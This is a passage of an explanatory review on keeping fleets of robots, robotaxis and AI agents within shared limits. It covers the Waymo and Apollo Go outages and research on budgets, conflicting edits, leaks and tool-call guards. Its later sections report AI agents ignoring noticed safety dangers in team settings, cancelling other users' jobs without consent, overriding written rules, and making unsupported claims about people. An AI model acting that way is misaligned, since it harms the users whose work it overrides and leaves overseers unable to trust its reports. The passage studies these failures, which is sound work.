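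In its statement at the time, Ocado did not say whether the central system gave conflicting instructions or a robot failed to carry out a correct one. The repair depends on which happened, because a better central planner would not help if a robot could not stop. The accident shows that robots on a centrally controlled grid can collide, and that the damage to a shared workplace can extend far beyond the robots involved.

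### When every car asks for help at once

Waymo's driverless taxis can request confirmation from a remote assistant when it is unclear how to proceed, and they wait for the answer. This creates a coupled constraint, because the number of cars that need help at any moment must not exceed the number of assistants available. This works as long as the cars need help at different times.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in nearly a third of San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some ask for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the checks during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

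Such a system can stall when cars request help too often. Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants, and an assistant takes half a minute to handle each request. If each car asks once an hour, about seven assistants are busy on average and cars almost never wait. If each car instead needs an answer after every five minutes of driving, the assistants can handle 40 requests a minute, which is enough to keep only 200 cars moving. The other 600 are stationary, and each waits 15 minutes for an answer. Waymo's actual ratio of cars to assistants is unknown, because the company declined to disclose it at a city hearing in March 2026, according to the county's transport authority, the SFCTA.

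Waymo (2026) stated in a filing to California's regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable problems in the first hours. Requests surged at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, or about two per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

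The SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis does not measure how many cars the dark signals stranded. Waymo's filing counts stops, and the same car can stop several times. Waymo also says that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help.

Waymo's hotline for first responders was a second shared service that became overloaded. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, records 31 calls to it by emergency dispatchers. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight,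 compared with six on the previous Saturday, and considers its count incomplete. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

As designed, each car yielded by stopping until it had an answer. One stopped car is usually a nuisance, but many can block a road, so each car's caution contributed to violating a second coupled constraint, that emergency vehicles must be able to get through. No component enforced either limit automatically, and Waymo's staff stepped in only after the backlog had formed. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

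Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo director explained that cars in such a region no longer need to ask about every dark signal. Removing the shared cause of the requests is more effective than hiring a few more assistants, but it works only for a cause that Waymo has foreseen.

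In the city's next large disruption, cars ran short of battery charge rather than remote help. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A battery reserve that covers ordinary delays gives little protection when one traffic jam delays dozens of cars for hours, and each car that runs out of power lengthens the jam for the others.

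San Francisco's agencies have asked the regulator to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet. Testing a plan with 100 cars may not show whether it would work with 1,000, because the same event can produce ten times as many requests at once in the larger fleet.

### One fault in a whole fleet

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. At least 100 cars stopped, according to traffic police cited in Firstpost's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure*. The police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure.

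凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column published a hundred days later, attributes the stoppage to lost communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which made each car stop where it was. The column also mentions several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Baidu has not confirmed this explanation of the stoppage. In September the company had still not published the cause or the repairs it made, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

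If the column is right, the cars stopped because they lost a shared service, whereas in San Francisco a shared service was overwhelmed. Help for passengers was also unreliable. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that one passenger said his emergency-button calls repeatedly disconnected and that he needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service. Another got through within seconds and could leave the car.

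Tests of individual cars may not reveal such a weakness, because each car's record can be the same whether the cars fail independently or together. Suppose each of 100 cars is stranded for one hour in every 1,000. If the failures are independent, at least one car is stranded about 10% of the time, but ten are almost never stranded at once. If all the cars fail together, all 100 are stranded 0.1% of the time and none are stranded otherwise.

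A common cause of failure is the worst case when the limit is on how many cars may fail at once, although it was harmless in the earlier example of ten agents, where the limit was on the chance of any failure.

Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan and resumed it in a few districts about four months later. Alvarez reported in April that China had also stopped issuing new permits for driverless fleets (*China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage*, 2026). Authorisations were in force again by July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026).

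A draft national standard, completed in June, would make cars less dependent on the cloud by requiring them to control themselves sensibly when their connection is unstable or remote help fails. But cars that run the same software may still respond identically to the same fault, so the standard's value will depend on whether the cars can leave the road clear instead of stopping on it.

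## Do these methods carry over to fleets of AI agents?

An AI agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software to do things such as send a payment, edit a file or search a database. When several agents use the same accounts and files at once, they face coupled constraints. Together they can overspend a shared budget, make conflicting changes, or give away a secret by each revealing a fact that is harmless on its own.

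### Two agents and one budget

Suppose two agents share an account with 100 dollars left, and each wants to spend 80. The result depends on whether they only check the balance or reserve the money first:

| Step | Check, then spend | Reserve, then spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 sees a balance of 100 | Agent 1 reserves 80, which leaves 20 |
| 2 | Agent 2 sees a balance of 100 | Agent 2 asks for 80, and the account refuses |
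| 3 | Agent 1 spends 80 | Agent 1 spends its 80 |
| 4 | Agent 2 spends 80 | Agent 2 waits or gives up |
| Total | 160, which is 60 too much | 80 |

Both agents in the first column checked correctly. As in the 0/1 example, either action is safe alone, but together they exceed the limit. Reserving prevents this because the account checks the balance and subtracts the 80 in one step, so no other agent can act on the old balance. An agent that doesn't know the exact price can reserve the highest possible amount and return what it doesn't use. The same method works for a rate limit, such as a cap on requests per minute.

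In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this with three agents that called a language model at the same time. Each call used 23 units, but the agents could not know this in advance and had to allow for 31.

| Method | Shared budget | Agents that could act | Total spending | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check, then spend | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Reserve from the shared budget | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
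| Equal quotas | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal quotas | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they demonstrate the mechanism but do not measure how often it occurs. The quotas had the same weakness as in other shared budgets. Each agent had 20 units, so none could reserve the 31 needed for a call, although the total budget had room for at least one.

Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports from 21 software projects of agents overrunning budgets. The reports come from public complaints, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is. Reserving budget also has limits. Khan's default estimates set aside four to six times the real cost, which leaves much of the budget idle. Some providers also charge for hidden reasoning that the agent's software cannot cap, so even a cautious reservation may be too small.

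### Changes that conflict

Agents that edit shared files can make a similar mistake. *S-Bus* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which two agents read the same version of a file and each saves a change without reading the file again. The second save overwrites the first agent's change without warning. Software can prevent this by rejecting a save if the file has changed since the agent read it.

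That check does not help when the agents change different things. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case on a live computer cluster. A faulty update had left three services running a bad version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service, while agent B had to create a test copy of one of them. Agent A listed the services before the copy existed, and agent B then copied one that agent A had not yet repaired. Both reported success, but the copy still had the bad version and was due to receive users' traffic at the next release.

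If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the good version. Neither agent made a mistake in its own task, so methods that search a log for one faulty agent would find none.

Databases prevent such conflicts with locks, which keep other programs from changing the data a program has read until it finishes. A database operation takes milliseconds, but an agent may read hundreds of files and then think for minutes. On ten tasks with conflicts, agents using locks blocked one another in a deadlock 0.81 times per run on average and worked only 4% faster than agents taking turns. Making agents start again after a conflict was 7% slower than taking turns and used 83% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Without coordination, only 13% of runs succeeded.

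Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, instead notifies an agent when something it has read changes. The agent judges whether the change affects its plan and repairs only the affected steps. Agents using CoAgent worked 1.4 times as fast as agents taking turns, and their correctness was within 5% of that of agents taking turns. However, the guarantee depends on the model's judgement, and in 5% of trials, agents using a cheap model misjudged whether a change mattered. Central transactions therefore suit quick operations such as payments better than tasks that last for minutes or hours.

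### Secrets in pieces

Combining individually safe pieces of information can also be unsafe. In an example from *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025), one company agent can match customer numbers to names, another can match the numbers to purchases, and a third can access insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. No agent can tell from its own answer whether the questioner now has enough information to infer this.

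Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios with both harmful and harmless combinations. A language model played the questioner and received a correct plan of what to ask, so the results are close to a worst case. The first number in each cell is the share of harmful combinations that the agents blocked, and the second is the share of harmless ones that succeeded:

| How agents decide whether to answer | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
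|---|---|---|---|
| Each considers only its own data | 31.1%, 68.9% | 34.1%, 65.9% | 70.5%, 63.6% |
| Each estimates what the questioner already knows | 88.8%, 57.1% | 96.6%, 52.9% | 94.2%, 61.6% |
| Agents share past questions and answers, and any one can refuse | 86.5%, 70.2% | 89.9%, 69.7% | 88.0%, 66.3% |

When Qwen and Gemini considered only their own data, they did no better than agents that refuse about a third of requests at random. Sharing the history of questions works somewhat like a central shield, because every agent can then judge the combination, but it still leaves many errors. When Patil and colleagues paired each harmful combination with a harmless one, even the best method handled both correctly in only 62% of pairs. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

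A single agent can also leak a secret through a series of searches. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,001 research tasks that combined private company documents with web searches. An observer who saw only the searches could sometimes work out facts from the documents. Training a small model with a penalty for such leaks cut the share of leaking runs from 34.0% to 6.5%, while its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. If a fleet divided the searches among agents, the penalty would have to cover their combined searches. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) concludes that controls on single steps do least to address leaks that come from combining information.

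Withholding information can harm coordination. In *CalBench* (2026), by Zou, Yao and colleagues, assistants arrange meetings without seeing one another's calendars. An assistant that doesn't disclose its user's commitments protects that user's privacy, but the other assistants need that information to divide the inconvenience fairly.

### When no agent looks after the whole

Agents may fail to protect a joint goal even when they know what it is. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average.

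The two goals were incompatible, so the test measured which one the agents would sacrifice. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient.

Over about 30 runs for each setup and model, teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points for the two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a single agent, or a team on one task, therefore does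 not reliably predict how a team will behave on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and when they noticed a danger outside their own part, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to others. Across the models, single agents' programs caught 24 points more cases than teams' programs. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

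This analysis cannot rule out that some other difference between teams and single agents caused both the behaviour and the gap. It also relied on a language model to label the behaviour. The same behaviour appeared in the news task, but it consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

In experiments, a group chat did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents. Neither did reviews by colleagues, separate reviewers or the manager, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. In the news task, it came close for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8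 points behind.

The specification alone helped less consistently and barely changed how often agents tested the program. It seems to have made each programmer's choices more cautious. A safety lead resembles a robot that takes responsibility for a whole safety condition, except that the lead can also change its teammates' work. All the tests used Claude models, so it is unclear how well these remedies work for other models.

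### One agent for each user or one for everyone

The programmers at least had a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different users but draw on one resource. They compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios in four settings. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

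| Setting | Shared limit | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs | token budget | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | testing machines and a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | full appointment calendar | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals, bookings and trips. The single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. These scores measure how well the groups used a limited resource, not how often they exceeded a limit.

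The causes differed between settings. In one research scenario, four users' jobs needed 288 million tokens but the budget was 100 million, so some jobs had to be given priority. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher scores, so a group can score well even when some of its members are treated unfairly.

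The personal assistants often placed orders before the user's request had reached the agent placing them. In at least 94% of completed team runs, the request had been sent to that agent, but it was in the agent's working context before the order in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues then added a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of previously failed runs succeeded with the check, compared with 46% when the runs were simply repeated. Allowing only a lead agent to place the order made almost no difference, with 47% succeeding.

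In the research setting, by contrast, teams with a lead did better than teams without one at every size. In the clinic, plain instructions were enough to raise the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95%, above the 84% of the single agent without them. The instructions told agents to book urgent patients the same day, use information from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call. Separate agents therefore don't necessarily do worse than a single agent, but designers have to find out why a particular team fails.

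### Checks before each action

Several systems now check an agent's tool calls against fixed rules before the calls take effect. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In tests with five Qwen models, agents without the guard made at least 33 forbidden calls, while agents with it made none. The design guarantees this result, because the guard blocks exactly the calls that count as violations. Telling agents which rule they had broken did not significantly change their success rate, which is a more informative finding.

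Other results on usefulness vary. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that a guard intervened in up to 94% of runs, and that agents often failed to find a permitted alternative in time. *Soteria* (2026) addresses this by giving the agent a verified plan to return to after a blocked call. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that a few simple rules can raise the success rate by preventing errors that would make a task impossible. Writing the rules takes work, which *NOMOS* (2026) reduces by automatically translating written policies into checks. The finished checks use no language model and rely only on tool results and users' messages, not on the agent's own claims.

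A guard on each agent would not prevent double spending. If two agents share a balance of 100 and each tries to pay 80, each guard would allow its own agent's payment. The check has to be at the account, where it covers every agent's payments. Checking the next payment is enough there, without the backward calculation that robots' shields need, because an agent can usually avoid further spending by doing nothing.

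This is no longer true if an action commits the agent to later costs. Suppose a server costs 5 dollars an hour and takes four hours to shut down without losing data. An agent that starts it must also reserve 20 dollars for the shutdown, much as a car needs room to brake.

A full shield needs a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, which an agent with open-ended tools does not have. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a copy of a confidential file unless the agent has since rewritten it. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, software can enforce the rule exactly. If the agent instead types commands into a general command line, software can enforce the rule only approximately, because each command is a string of text that could do almost anything. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) adds that a guard may misjudge whether a rule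 applies and cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email.

Designers can recover part of the guarantee by replacing the command line with narrow tools. This need not make agents less capable. On a system that offered only a command line, CoAgent built a library of 25 tools as it worked, and its agents completed 63 of 71 tasks, up from 45.

### Budgets for network defenders

Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, applied both a Lagrangian penalty and a shield to software agents. Five agents defend a simulated company network. They are trained neural networks, not language models, but their actions have similar side effects. Restoring an infected computer, for example, takes it offline. In each episode of 500 steps, the team may restore at most 50 computers, restore at most 10 of them without visible signs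 of an attack, and make at most 20 firewall changes. Each method had three training runs, with 200 test episodes per run:

| Method | Average restorations (budget 50) | Episodes over this budget |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 355.4 | 100% |
| Penalty and a simple budget check | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Penalty, risk estimates and a more elaborate shield | 48.2 | 13.8% |

The most elaborate method stayed within the budget on average but exceeded it in about one episode in seven. Neither the penalty nor the shield rules this out, because the penalty responds to average use of the budget and the shield blocks restorations only once the budget has reached zero. If one restoration is left and all five agents choose to restore a computer in the same step, the shield permits all five, and the team ends up four over budget. This is the double-spending problem again, and reserving each restoration beforehand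 would prevent it. Silva does not claim a formal guarantee.

### Rules in ordinary language

Many rules exist only in words. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, introduced SMALL, a method that turns a sentence such as "avoid blue obstacles" into a training cost. In a 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues describe the steps. One language model shortens the rule. Another converts the rule and a description of what agent $i$ observes into lists of numbers, so that a program can measure how similar they are. A third model answers whether the agent has broken the rule. The predicted cost is

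$$\hat c_t^{\,i}=v_t^i\cdot \mathrm{sim}(E_l,E_{o,t}^i)$$

where $v_t^i$ is 1 if the model finds a violation at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity between the rule $E_l$ and the observation $E_{o,t}^i$. The agents then train with a Lagrange multiplier on these costs. In simulated navigation tasks, they earned about as much reward as agents trained with other methods and broke the rules significantly less often.

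SMALL saves designers from writing a cost function, but it adds sources of error. If the model overlooks a violation, the cost is zero and the agent learns that the behaviour is acceptable. The size of the cost depends on how closely two texts match, not on how much harm the violation does. Each prediction also depends on one agent's observations, so a cap on the fleet's total spending would not affect training unless the agents could observe that total. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides no formal safety guarantee.

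Agents built on language models can read a contract directly, without such training, but their compliance varies. The instructions in the clinic worked very well, but in the personal-assistant setting, agents kept overriding one another even after receiving written rules against it. Agents may also rely on false reports. In 58% of Opus 5 team runs in the personal-assistant setting, an agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support.

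This is a problem for local shields and circular contracts, whose guarantees hold only while every agent keeps its promises. A designer can use software to enforce the promises that it can check. For example, an account quota can enforce "spend no more than 20 dollars", but keeping a promise to "respect other users' priorities" still depends on the agent's judgement.

### Copies that fail together

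Agents may also break their promises at the same time if they all run on the same model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents made the same errors on forecasting questions. The correlation between copies of one model was 0.68, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. A standard formula converts a correlation $\rho$ among $N$ agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

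$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Ten copies were therefore equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Agents from different model families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them were equivalent to about 2.2. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting providers or model families can overstate how independent a group is.

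A risk budget based on the sum of the agents' separate risks is safe even if their errors are correlated. A designer who instead multiplies the risks, expecting one agent to catch another's mistakes, can underestimate the total risk. Suppose three agents check every payment and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, 0.1% of bad payments get past all three, but if the agents are copies that always miss the same ones, 10% get through. Forecasting errors may not predict safety failures exactly, so a designer has to measure the correlation on the task itself.

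Similar agents can also waste a shared resource by all making the same choice. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents could complete eight jobs only if at least six chose option A and at least two chose option B. Giving each agent a different random number hardly changed how often one model chose A overall, but the choices were better mixed within groups, and 9 of 24 groups completed all eight jobs. These agents needed separate numbers to make different choices, whereas the agents in Alatur and colleagues' two-agent game needed a shared coin to make matching ones.

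### For and against a central authority

Double spending is the clearest case for central enforcement, because a single account can enforce a limit that separate agents exceed even when each checks carefully. A central agent can also decide whose work matters most, which the teams in the research setting often failed to do.

If a central component fails, however, every agent that depends on it either stops or acts without a check. Stopping may be harmless for a shopping agent but not for one halfway through moving a hospital's records. Quotas handed out in advance let agents continue during an outage.

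Central control also concentrates power. When users want nearly three times as many tokens as they have, whoever sets the priorities largely decides whose work gets done. That person or company may also learn what every user is working on. Agents with different owners may not accept such an authority. Paliskara and colleagues note that systems that arise without a common designer do not always have a team lead. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, warns that one agent's error can spread when others accept its output, especially if they share a model and communicate in ordinary language.

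These objections are weaker against a narrow check than against a central planner. Reserving money from an account requires knowing the amount and the balance, but not what the money is for. The bank, software host or model provider that owns the resource usually controls access to it already, so the check gives it little new power. Agents with different owners can then plan separately and still keep to the limit.

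A secret is harder to protect this way when different parties hold pieces of it. If three companies each hold one of the facts about John, no common account covers all their answers. The companies would have to create a shared record of who has asked what, and that record would itself be sensitive.
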